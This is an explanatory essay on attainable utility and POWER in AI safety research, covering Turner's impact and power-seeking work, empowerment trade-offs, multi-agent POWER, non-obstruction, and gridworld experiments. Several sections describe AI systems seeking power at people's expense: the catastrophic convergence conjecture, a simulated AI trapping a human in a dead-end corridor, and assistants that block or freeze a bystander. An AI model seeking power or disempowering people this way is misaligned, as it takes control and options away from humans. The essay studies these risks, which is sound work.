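Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 gives every goal the same room to rise or fall, but the result depends on how good an outcome one is willing to imagine. If someone with goal B thinks of an outcome worth 2 in the original units, which nobody could bring about, B's loss shrinks to 0.05 and the average becomes +0.075, even though the event and everyone's real prospects are the same as before.

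Dividing each change by the value before the event avoids this problem, but the result depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every value of B would again leave all plans in the same order, but B would then fall from 1.3 to 1.2, a loss of about 8 per cent instead of 33. The scaling in AUP's penalty doesn't settle the choice of units either, because doubling the rewards of only one auxiliary goal still gives that goal more influence.

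Heitzig and Potham's all-or-nothing goals avoid the problem of scale, but such a goal can't represent how much better one outcome is than another. The angler's small fish at the pond would have to count as either a success or a failure.

Counting how many goals gain and how many lose requires no units, but it ignores the size of each change. If one goal gains 0.9 and two goals lose 0.2 each, most goals lose even though the average change is about +0.17. Turner and colleagues describe a related gap between the mean and the median, and give an example of a world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

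Their theorem about rearrangements avoids the problem of units because it covers every bounded distribution. A distribution in which B has larger numbers is another distribution, with its own orbit and its own count of cases. But the theorem only establishes which of two states has at least as much POWER in most cases, so measuring the size of the goal-independent part still requires a scale.

The choice of scale can't change the sign of the average when every affected goal loses or every affected goal gains. Closing the bridge harms the fishing goal and helps no goal, so the average change is negative in any units. The average loss of 2.25, however, depends on giving quiet and fishing the same top reward of 1. Doubling the fishing rewards would make it 4.5.

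## Whether the two parts trade off for a single agent

Turner wrote that value impact and objective impact "don't trade off against each other", because they are only a way of splitting up the total impact on one agent. He was answering a reader of *Reframing Impact* who kept getting confused by the difference. The reader had imagined a woman whose badly paid job does her clients a lot of good, and asked whether the job's objective impact was robbing her of the chance to realise her own values. Turner gave the example of Mary, who gets a raise and learns that Bob likes her. The raise is an objective impact and Bob's feelings are a value impact, and Mary is glad of both.

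The reader's question mixes impacts on different agents. The clients' gain is an impact on the clients, and it matters to the woman only as far as she cares about them. But if she turned down a better-paid job that she would have found dull, she gave up some of her general ability to achieve goals in exchange for more of what she particularly wanted. The story about Mary doesn't cover that case. Whether the two parts trade off depends on whether one is adding up a single impact, comparing different goals or making a choice.

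### Adding up and averaging

Both parts can be positive for the same event. If the agent that values three options at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gains a fourth worth 1.0, its attainable utility rises by 0.1. If all values are uniform draws from 0 to 1, the average over goals rises from 3/4 to 4/5, so 0.05 of the gain is goal-independent and the other 0.05 is goal-relative. Both parts are also positive in Mary's good day.

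If the fourth option is worth only 0.92, the agent gains 0.02. The goal-independent part is still 0.05, so the goal-relative part is −0.03. For a fixed total, one part can grow only if the other shrinks, but this is true of any number split in two.

Comparing goals gives a different result, because the goal-relative parts average to zero over the goal distribution. The fourth option is the best one for a quarter of goals, which gain 0.2 each on average, while the rest gain nothing. The average gain is therefore 0.05. The first group is 0.15 above it on average and the second is 0.05 below, and these differences cancel out when weighted by each group's share of goals. So whenever one goal gains more than average from an event, others must gain less than average. They needn't lose anything, though, and in this example no goal is worse off than before.

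### Boarding now or waiting

A real trade-off can appear when the agent has to choose. Suppose the three options are boats to three islands. Boarding a boat gives the traveller its value once and takes her away permanently. She can board now or wait one period for the next sailing, and her discount rate is 0.9.

| | Her own goal | Average over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one period, then choose | 0.81 | 0.675 |
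| Board the best boat now | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Difference | +0.09 | −0.175 |

Boarding brings her reward forward, which is worth 0.09 to her. It also leaves her with one island instead of a choice of three, and an agent with a random goal would get only 0.5 on average from that island. The goal-independent part of boarding is therefore −0.175, a loss of general ability larger than her 0.09 gain, and the goal-relative part is +0.265.

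The effect of boarding early depends on how patient she is. At a discount rate of 1, she loses nothing by waiting, so boarding early leaves her own value unchanged but lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, boarding early raises her own value from 0.45 to 0.9 and the average from 0.375 to 0.5, because an island picked at random today is worth more than a free choice tomorrow. In this example, the two parts move in opposite directions only at discount rates between two-thirds and 1.

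The baseline also matters. The traveller could have boarded all along, so her attainable utility was already 0.9 before she moved, and boarding has no impact on her compared with what she expected. The average falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and a goal-relative part of +0.25 offsets that fall.

The total is zero at every step of an agent's best plan, as it was when the angler walked to the harbour. For any other goal, the step is at most as good as that goal's own best move. On this baseline, the average can therefore stay level or fall when an agent uses an ability, but it can't rise.

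People build up general ability by their own efforts, and comparing before and after shows this. If the traveller starts one period's walk away from the quay, walking there raises her own value from 0.81 to 0.9 and the average from 0.675 to 0.75. She faces no trade-off on the walk, because every boat leaves from the quay. The average falls to 0.5 only when she boards. Turner gives a similar case in his dissertation, where a policy gains as much POWER as it can at one state and as little as it can at the next. He compares it to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

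For this reason he ranks *actions* at a given state by the POWER they lead to, rather than sorting whole policies into those that seek POWER and those that don't. The ranking can change with the discount rate. When the rate is near 0 and each action has only one possible result, the top action leads to the state from which the agent can reach the most states in one step. When the rate is 1, an agent that can stay in its current state can't expect any action to increase its POWER, so staying ranks at least as high as any other action.

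### When general ability is worth its price

If the traveller is sure of her goal, she should board, because the 0.175 she gives up would have been useful only to people with other goals. In Thorstad's restatement of Turner's idea, a state's power is the value of the best policy there when the rewards are known. An agent that is certain of its goal therefore faces no trade-off between the two parts.

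The calculation changes if the traveller doubts her judgement of the islands. Suppose she thinks it is correct with probability p, and that otherwise the islands' values are fresh random draws, which she will learn before the next sailing. Boarding now is worth 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) and waiting is worth 0.81p + 0.675(1 − p). Waiting is better if p is below about 0.66, so she should wait if she thinks the chance that she is wrong is even a little over one in three.

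Turner studies a similar problem in which an assistant has to start work before a person tells it the goal. He proves that the assistant's expected score reduces to a trade-off between average reward and POWER. The assistant therefore has a reason to care about both, even though nobody has told it to value options.

Preparing for the worst case instead of the average does not remove the conflict between opposed goals. Turner measures a policy's loss on a goal by *proportional regret*, the share of the gap between the best and worst possible results that the policy loses. If two goals are exact opposites, every policy loses at least half of the gap on at least one of them. In his example, an agent that can sit in either of two rooms can do no better than alternate between them, which gives anyone who wanted a particular room half of what was attainable.

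A later correction helps if the agent can go back. Suppose a supervisor switches the agent to the best plan for the true goal after t steps, and the agent can then return to its starting point within k steps. Its proportional regret is at most

$$1-\gamma^{t+k}$$

With t = 5 and k = 3, this is 0.57 at γ = 0.9 and 0.08 at γ = 0.99. But if the first move is irreversible, the regret can be total whatever the agent does. Turner gives an example of a small world like this, in which one of the two first moves intuitively destroys fewer options. Minimising the average over goals gives the agent a reason to keep the extra options, but minimising the worst case does not, because the worst case is equally bad for both moves.

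*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on machines that help people whose goals are unknown, also links the two quantities. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, maximising a person's empowerment puts a lower bound on the square of the reward the person gets, averaged over possible goals. The proof assumes that the person sometimes makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The result supports raising general ability when the goal is unknown, but it guarantees nothing for a particular person, whose goal may be one of those that do worse than average.

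### Any real choice has an opportunity cost

Turner defines an action as having an *opportunity cost* when it makes an agent more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. He states a theorem that an environment has opportunity cost exactly when at least one of its states has more than one possible future. An agent in an environment without opportunity cost would therefore have no choices.

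The reason is easy to see when each action has only one possible result. If each state has only one future, the agent has no alternative to give up. If some state has two, then at some point the agent can move to either of two different states. One goal could reward only being in the first of these states, and another only being in the second. If the agent moves to the first, it collects the first goal's reward at once but needs at least one more step to reach the second state, so discounting reduces the value it gets for the second goal. The reverse holds if it moves to the second, so either way the agent gets less value for one of the goals than it could have.

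Even choices an agent can undo involve this trade-off. Suppose the paths in the town run both ways, so an agent can walk from the pond back through home to the harbour. At γ = 0.9, being at the pond is worth 10 under a goal that rewards only the pond and 8.1 under a goal that rewards only the harbour, which is two steps away. At the harbour, the values are reversed.

The average for these two goals is 9.05 in both places. So choosing between the pond and the harbour sets back one goal without affecting general ability, at least if these are the only goals that count. The theorem implies that some pair of goals conflicts wherever there is a choice, but not that an agent has to give up general ability to pursue its own goal. For example, walking to the quay improved both the traveller's general ability and their ability to achieve their own goal.

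Turner's theorem assumes a discount rate below 1. He credits Rohin Shah with the interpretation that an infinitely farsighted agent could, in a sense, be in more than one place at once. In the town with two-way paths, a short detour doesn't change the long-run average, so the loss disappears at γ = 1. With the original one-way paths, the loss remains because an agent at the pond can never return to the harbour.

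### General ability as a goal

An agent might try to avoid the trade-off by making general ability its only goal. But Turner remarks that in most finite Markov decision processes, no reward function has POWER as its optimal value function. His reason is that attainable utility can't change too quickly from one state to the next while an agent follows its best plan, whereas POWER can drop suddenly.

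This seems to need a limit on the size of the rewards. Without one, we can run the step-by-step equation for optimal value backwards and get a suitable reward for every state:

$$R(s)=\mathrm{POWER}(s)-\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{POWER}(s')$$

In the town with one-way paths, γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards, POWER is 0.75 at home and 0.5 elsewhere. The equation gives a reward of 0.075 per step at home and 0.05 at the pond or the harbour. Staying at home forever is the best plan for this goal and is worth 0.075/(1 − 0.9) = 0.75, which equals the POWER there.

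With a limit on rewards, Turner's argument can work, at least for the average optimal value that POWER is based on. Suppose an agent at home has to leave for the pond or the harbour at the next step. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average optimal value is 6.5 at home and 5 at either of the other places. A single goal with those attainable utilities would need a reward at home of 6.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 2, twice the maximum.

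Turner adds that there are still reward functions whose only optimal policy is to go to the states with the highest POWER. In the town, such an agent never leaves home. It keeps every option open but never uses any of them, which would satisfy neither the angler nor the man who likes the pond.

### What a goal costs in empowerment

Two researchers at the University of Hertfordshire measured how much of this flexibility an agent loses when it has somewhere to go. Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-directed Empowerment*, start from ordinary empowerment and add a condition:

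$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;S')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,A^h)\right]\ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Here $A^h$ is a sequence of h actions, fixed in advance, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence and then follows the best plan for its goal. A mixture of sequences is allowed only if its average value reaches the required level $\bar{Q}_s$. The result is the most empowerment, in bits, that the agent can have while still doing that well at its task. In the experiments, a number μ sets how much weight the task gets relative to each bit of empowerment. At μ = 0 the measure is ordinary empowerment, and at very high values the agent follows the best plan.

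Their worlds are grids in which the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal. A move usually succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips sideways. On a 9 × 9 grid with walls, an agent that looked two steps ahead and ignored the goal averaged 1.93 bits of empowerment across all cells. If it spent two steps this way before heading for the goal, it lost 1.78 more points than if it had set off at once, so it would arrive nearly two steps later. As μ rose, the agent's empowerment and this extra loss both fell towards zero.

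Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this an "opportunity cost" relationship, and describe the difference from the original 1.93 bits as the empowerment the agent invests in its goal. At μ = 0.25, the agent always reached the goal but went through the more open parts of the grid where it could. At μ = 128, it took the best route from every cell and had almost no empowerment left, except in four cells where it still had about 0.4 bits because several pairs of moves led towards the goal almost equally well.

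The size of the trade-off varied from place to place. In a 23 × 23 maze, the agent had fewer bits along the straight lines leading directly to the goal, since any other move would have lost time. It also had fewer bits as it got closer to the goal, because many routes are about equally good from far away, but the last few steps have to be exact.

Low values of μ produced odd behaviour. On a 12 × 12 grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent could do little except go forwards or back. The agent stopped at the entrance when μ was 0.03 and one cell further in when μ was 0.04. When μ was 0.17, it went all the way through.

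The measured loss from stopping is smaller than the actual loss. The required value $\bar{Q}_s$ is calculated as if the agent will take the best route once its few steps are over. But the agent repeats the calculation at every step and gets the same answer, so it keeps standing still and losing a point per step. Similarly, the traveller with a discount rate of 1 can skip any one sailing without loss, but she gets nothing if she skips them all.

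Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that unused empowerment helps an agent if its goal changes. They tested this on an 18 × 18 grid, where an agent following the best plan took a tunnel and one with μ = 0.03 took a longer, more open route. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place, and each agent worked out a new route to it. Over 10,000 runs, the agent on the open route did no worse than the other after the change, and perhaps slightly better.

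That is weak support, particularly because the researchers counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved. Their comparison therefore leaves out the extra time the longer route takes if the goal stays where it is. Their result does fit the calculation about the traveller, in which keeping options open was worthwhile only if she was fairly likely to need them.

In another experiment, the agent could reach one goal through cells with an extra penalty of half a point, or another through cells where it was much more likely to slip. With μ at 10.2, it took the slippery route, which also had the highest expected reward. With μ at 6.7, it took the route with the penalty, where it had more control over its movement. In both cases it first went up the middle of the grid, where it could still turn towards either goal until the routes divided.

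### The lottery winner's logging company

In one of Turner's exercises for readers, you win the lottery, spend most of the cash on a majority stake in a big logging company, and two months later the company fails. He asks what happens to your various attainable utilities at each step.

Suppose the prize is 100 in cash, and it is worth 100 to an agent with any of nineteen out of twenty possible goals. The winner has the twentieth goal, which is to decide how the company treats its forests. The prize is worth 150 to her because she can buy control of the company for 90. After buying it, she has 10 in cash and a stake she could sell for 70. The bankruptcy leaves her with only the 10.

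| Event | Total impact on her | Goal-independent part | Goal-relative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the lottery | +150 | +102.5 | +47.5 |
| Buys the stake | 0 | −19 | +19 |
| Company fails | −140 | −73.5 | −66.5 |
| Whole story | +10 | +10 | 0 |

The win raises both parts, like Mary's good day. The purchase has no impact on her as a whole, since her attainable utility already included it, but it turns some general ability into something that suits her goal better than most. The failure destroys both. (For simplicity, the numbers assume that she saw no risk of failure. If she had, the prize would have been worth less than 150 to her from the start.)

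The split of the last loss depends on whether she could have changed her mind and sold the stake. If nobody would have bought it from her, the purchase reduces her general ability by 85.5 instead of 19, and the goal-independent part of the bankruptcy is only −7, although the total is still −140. Most of her loss of general ability then happens when she signs the contract, two months before the company fails, so someone who looked only at the day of the failure would think she had lost almost nothing of general use.

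## Whether one agent's gain is another's loss

When the lottery winner bought the logging company, she reduced her own general ability. Often, an agent's gain reduces somebody else's ability instead. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), Turner asks the reader to imagine building a settlement by a polluted river, on land with gems and room for a farm. In this scenario, Turner then seizes the place, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the reader out.

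He can now trade the gems or plant crops, and the reader can't do either. Neither of them can get clean water there, but that was already true. The reader's loss is mostly goal-independent, because it would be much the same whether she wanted to trade, farm or just have somewhere to sleep. There are a few exceptions. For example, if she only wanted somebody to farm the land, and he farms it, she loses nothing.

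Turner points out that he could still give the reader what she wants by moving out. His ability to achieve her goal is therefore high, while her own is low. His ability doesn't help her unless he actually means to leave, so his likely behaviour has to count as part of her situation. He took the land because he wanted it for his own purposes and she was in the way, not because he wanted to hurt her.

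### Objective and value-specific catastrophes

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. It is an *objective catastrophe* if it does this to many agents with different goals, and a *value-specific catastrophe* if it does this only to agents with particular goals.

After an asteroid strikes the Earth, people, AI systems and trout can no longer survive or look at blue things, and people and AI systems can no longer build red cubes. Such a loss counts even if the agents don't exist, since breaking an empty fish tank still destroys a fish's ability to live there. As an example of a value-specific catastrophe, Turner imagines an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single tied shoe destroys all value for that agent.

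As in his reply to Shah's example about Go, Turner holds that most human catastrophes are objective, although he accepts the common argument in AI alignment that human values are fragile. For example, a mind that shared all of them except the dislike of monotony might replay one pleasant experience forever. But he thinks people's *attainable utility* is much less fragile than their values. As long as people have energy, time, resources and competence, they can build something good, and a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving things in another. If human goals were as fragile as the shoelace goal, learning that some particular thing had once happened would partly spoil the whole universe for us, which he finds unrealistic.

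Martín Soto, a commenter, did find it realistic. He wrote that people care so much about extreme suffering that an event like the Holocaust may outweigh any good they could still do. This is a fair objection to the claim about how people value history, but a weaker one to the claim about ability, because someone who regrets the past that deeply can still make the future better or worse.

Turner also considers an event that traumatises every human being but does not affect trout or AI systems. He argues that it damages people's general ability to achieve goals, since traumatised people would also be worse at building red cubes or staying alive. On his account, the impact is therefore not value-specific, even though only humans suffer it.

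Another commenter, Andrew Jacob Sauer, thought that the word "catastrophe" hid differences of degree. Sauer argued that an asteroid strike at least prevents all future torture, and that an AI system built to make people suffer would be far worse than one that killed everybody while turning the planet into paperclips. If the first system were about to escape, it would be better to release the second. TurnTrout agreed, and said he had never meant that every catastrophe was the worst possible outcome. On the two-part account, people's general ability is near its minimum in both cases because they have almost no choices left. The cases differ in what people are stuck with, which is a goal-relative difference.

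### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner conjectures that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He calls a goal aligned if the best plans for it do what people want, and a plan counts as best only if it remains best as the agent comes to care more about the distant future.

The conjecture rests on two claims. First, humanity's long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high as long as people control the future. Second, an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. If both are true, catastrophes for humanity happen when people lose control of the future because agents gain power for their own ends.

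Turner wrote "tend to" because there are exceptions. A goal whose only best plan is to do nothing isn't aligned, but it is usually harmless. A commenter called Pattern noted that it would be harmful in an asteroid defence system when an asteroid was approaching. An "evil" goal, such as hurting people for its own sake, leads to catastrophe even if the agent doesn't need power as a means. An AI system could also cause a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid, but Turner would call that an accident, not a result of what the best plan requires.

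The conjecture is also limited to a single capable agent in the real world or somewhere about as complicated, so an unbeatable player of noughts and crosses is not a counterexample. It leaves out the harm that might come from many people deploying such agents at once. It is informal, as Rafael Harth noted in his summary. Nobody has specified a distribution over unaligned goals or said how large a share of them "tend to" requires. Turner has since added his warning about treating reward functions as goals.

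Joe Collman worried that readers would accept a weak reading of Turner's conjecture and then draw conclusions that need a stronger one. He compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. That is true, but they wouldn't survive with oxygen either, because other conditions on the moon would kill them. Likewise, power-seeking could be what usually makes unaligned goals catastrophic even if those goals would still be catastrophic without it. Turner meant the stronger reading, which Collman put roughly as the claim that if the best plan for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. Only this reading gives grounds for hoping to make an agent safe by removing its incentive to gain power.

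### Ogre and Giant

Agents with the same goal can still fight each other. Turner gives the example of two agents, Ogre and Giant, that have identical reward functions and each receive reward for being powerful.

Turner starts with an easier case, in which two agents each receive reward for drinking coffee. They compete for the coffee because each agent's reward depends on what *it* drinks. He calls such goals indexical, like the word "I", which refers to whoever uses it. If both agents wanted the pot empty and didn't care who drank from it, they would not compete.

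Ogre and Giant can't both be king, as Turner puts it. Most goals need resources, so Ogre needs them to be powerful, but Giant needs the same resources to stay powerful and will stop Ogre from using them. Each could therefore become more powerful by overthrowing the other.

Turner thinks the reasoning also applies to agents that want power only as a means, because they compete for resources too. That depends on how plentiful resources are and whether the agents can reach each other. He acknowledges that power-seekers may take a while to come into conflict.

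### Two markets

To make this precise, one needs a version of POWER for several agents at once. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, provide one. (midco is Jacob Stavrianos, who did the work with Turner as his mentor.) They use a *Bayesian game*, in which each player first learns its own goal, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then act at the same time without knowing the others' goals. A player's POWER is the best it could do against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have:

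$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a} f_i(t_i,a,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is player i's goal, σ₋ᵢ is what everyone else does, and $f_i$ is the reward player i can then expect from action a.

The main result is that in a *constant-sum game*, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. This follows because each player's POWER is at least the reward it actually gets, since it could always keep its current strategy. The rewards add up to c, so the POWER adds up to c if no player could do better by switching, and to more than c otherwise.

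Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners. Each plays so badly that the other could easily win, so both have the power to win, although only one will. As they improve, each loses the power to benefit from the other's mistakes.

Suppose Ann and Ben sell ice cream to the same ten customers, and each sets up a stall either in the square or by the bridge. If they choose the same place, they get five customers each. If they choose different places, whoever is in the square gets seven and the other gets three. In a different town, the two stalls attract a crowd when they stand together. There, each seller gets eight customers if both are in the square, six if both are by the bridge and only three if they are apart. The table gives Ann's POWER, then Ben's, then the total:

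| Where they set up | Ten customers to divide | Stalls that attract a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the bridge | 7 + 7 = 14 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Ann in the square, Ben by the bridge | 7 + 5 = 12 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Both in the square | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

In the first town, the total falls from 14 to 10 as each seller moves to the better pitch. For example, when Ben is by the bridge and Ann is in the square, he gets three customers but could have had five. Ann gets seven, so the two customers Ben could win back are counted for both sellers. Once both are in the square, neither is making a mistake the other can exploit, and one seller can gain a customer only if the other loses one. In the second town, the same moves raise the total from 12 to 16.

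Whether Ann's gain is Ben's loss depends on whether the outcomes that are good for her are also good for him. It doesn't depend on the kind of thing they want, since both sellers want customers in both towns. In the first town, every customer Ann gains comes from Ben, so an outcome that is good for her is never good for him. In the second, they always have the same number of customers, so an outcome that is good for one is good for the other.

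Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, their POWER adds up to the highest possible total. The second town suggests that this also requires some coordination. If both sellers are by the bridge, neither will move alone, since that would cut their customers from six to three. This is a Nash equilibrium, but their total is 12 instead of 16.

Even pure rivals can all lose if an event shrinks the total they compete for. If a flood kept six of the ten customers in the first town at home, and the sellers divided the other four equally, the total would fall from 10 to 4. An asteroid can therefore be an objective catastrophe even for agents in an otherwise constant-sum contest.

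One reader found the theorem correct but underwhelming, because it seemed fairly obvious that playing better in a zero-sum game leaves opponents less room. Stavrianos replied that he wanted a more general link between how similar players' goals are and how scarce power is. The follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games and games with identical rewards as two extremes of this link, which remains a hypothesis.

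The theorem applies only if the rewards add up to c for *every* combination of goals the players might have. If Ann might have wanted a quiet afternoon instead of customers, Ben would have had to want the opposite. Agents with unrelated goals don't meet this condition, and they are the in-between case that matters most for the conjecture.

### Unrelated goals in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured what happens in that case. Their experiments have two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The human first learns the best plan for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random, which represents the time before the AI is built. The researchers then freeze the human's plans and let the AI learn the best response to them for its own random goals. They freeze the plans because they assume an AI system would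 learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still.

They then calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' POWER always rises and falls together, in exact proportion. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

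On a small grid of nine cells, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was exactly 1 when they had identical rewards and about −0.5 when their rewards were independent. In mixtures of the two cases, the correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. So in this world, the AI's goals had to be somewhat similar to the human's, not just unrelated, before one agent's gain in POWER stopped tending to come with the other's loss.

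The larger experiment used a maze with 31 cells and only independent rewards. In one version the agents could pass through each other, and in the other they couldn't occupy the same cell.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Making the agents solid reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents but increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked the other's next step, so they shared a reason to keep apart. When the agents were far-sighted, the AI could also trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the positions from which it could do this, and the human's POWER was low there. This benefit to the AI appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above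 a discount rate of 0.9.

Harris describes the results as direct experimental evidence that agents with unrelated final goals tend to compete over the means, at least in these settings. The settings matter because the random goals give a separate reward to each combination of both agents' positions, so the human always cares where the AI is standing, even when the two can pass through each other. Most of what the angler wants doesn't depend on where a stranger stands. The human also never adapts to the AI, which presumably makes the human easier to exploit. A negative correlation across positions means only that the agents tend to rank positions differently, not that one gains whatever the other loses.

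### Getting in nobody's way

If powerful agents can harm people without meaning to, one response is to require that they leave people's abilities intact. Turner calls an AI system *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on doesn't make the human less able to achieve any goal in the set. Formally, for every goal P in the set,

$$V_P(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_P(\text{off})$$

where $V_P$ is the value the human would get if P were her goal and she followed her own plan for it. Her plan may be far from the best one.

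In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, doughnuts and dogs, and she has no further say. Whatever it chooses obstructs some goal, since pancakes are worse for anyone who would have preferred a dog, and dogs are worse for anyone who would have preferred doughnuts. An AI system can avoid obstructing a wide range of goals only if the outcome still depends on what the person wants. One way to ensure this is to let people correct the system. Another is for the AI to give someone a lot of money and shut down, as in a different example of Turner's, because the money would help her whether she wanted to achieve something or prevent it.

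He pictures this as a graph with all possible goals along the bottom and the human's attainable utility as the height. Without the AI, the line is fairly flat, because people can do moderately well at many things if they try. If someone turns on an AI that maximises the number of paperclips, the line rises to a tall spike at "make paperclips" and drops almost to zero everywhere else. A spike is good for people only if it is at the exact goal they have. A non-obstructive system may raise the line anywhere but must not lower it for any goal in the set.

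Because this standard compares each goal only with itself, it needs no weights or common scale, unlike an average such as POWER. If an AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals, it can't lower the human's average ability over those goals, however they are weighted. But even a huge gain for one goal can't make up for a tiny loss for another.

A published critique focuses on this drawback. It argues that the landscape is probably spiky already, because people are getting better at reshaping the world and may aim at the wrong thing. Suppose that, without the AI, people would mistakenly build a utopia for lovers of 1980s hairstyles, so that this goal would be extremely well served. If the goal is in the set, a non-obstructive AI has to keep it that well served, even if people would later regret it, and might have to act early to stop them from changing course. The standard therefore locks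 in whatever goals are already well served.

A rule against lowering people's attainable utility for any goal they might have can also forbid useful advice. Suppose people are pursuing a plan that is ideal for goal Q but achieves only 40 per cent as much for goal P, and they don't yet know which goal they have. The AI knows another plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and much better for P. People would be glad to hear about it, but telling them would lower their attainable utility for Q by 1 per cent, so the AI must stay silent.

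Turner accepted that the standard would protect existing spikes and that one could do better than non-obstruction, but he doubted that the landscape would be so spiky without the AI. He also said that he had meant the definition as a way to think about why people want AI systems they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to follow. It was no more a method for building such a system than Kepler's laws are a method for getting to the moon. After the two talked, the critic reported that they agreed there was a problem and that Turner had suggested allowing a small margin. The critic gave the example of requiring that people keep at least 98 per cent of what they could have attained for every goal.

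That margin would let the AI give the advice about P and Q, but not if the better plan left Q 5 per cent worse off. Margins also add up if the baseline keeps moving. If people turned on 35 AI systems one after another, and each took 2 per cent of what was left, people would keep slightly less than half of what they started with. Turner has a similar worry about systems that each push people a little further towards clicking on advertisements. He would therefore compare each new system with an earlier state, such as the early twenty-first century, rather than with the world that previous systems have changed.

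### Helping one person at another's expense

Non-obstruction protects the abilities of whoever turns the system on, but other people may be worse off. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes experiments with an assistant on a grid with two simulated people, a user it was trained to help and a bystander. Both people were trying to reach a goal square, and in the first experiments they could stand on it together, so they had no need to compete. The assistant still harmed the bystander while raising the user's empowerment, in one layout by blocking a hallway with a box.

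Those layouts were hand-picked. For a revised version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid. They trained one kind of assistant to raise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been with a randomly acting assistant.

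| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered. The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant had more ways to act. The 96 per cent comes from an assistant that kept freezing the bystander. The researchers suggest it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. The other kind of assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since it already assumed the bystander would move at random.

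An assistant that tries to learn what its user wants can be just as bad for everyone else, or worse, so the problem isn't unique to empowerment. The result also fits the two markets, because the layouts and the people's goals were the same for both kinds of assistant. How often the bystander lost out depended on what the assistant did, not only on whether the two people's interests conflicted.

The choice of baseline makes some of these numbers look worse. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box alone because moving it did nothing for the user, while an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it. Compared with having no assistant, this bystander lost nothing. The researchers describe this as a case of omission.

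They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about whom it should favour. A plain sum can also rise while one person loses almost all their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula designed to discourage that outcome.
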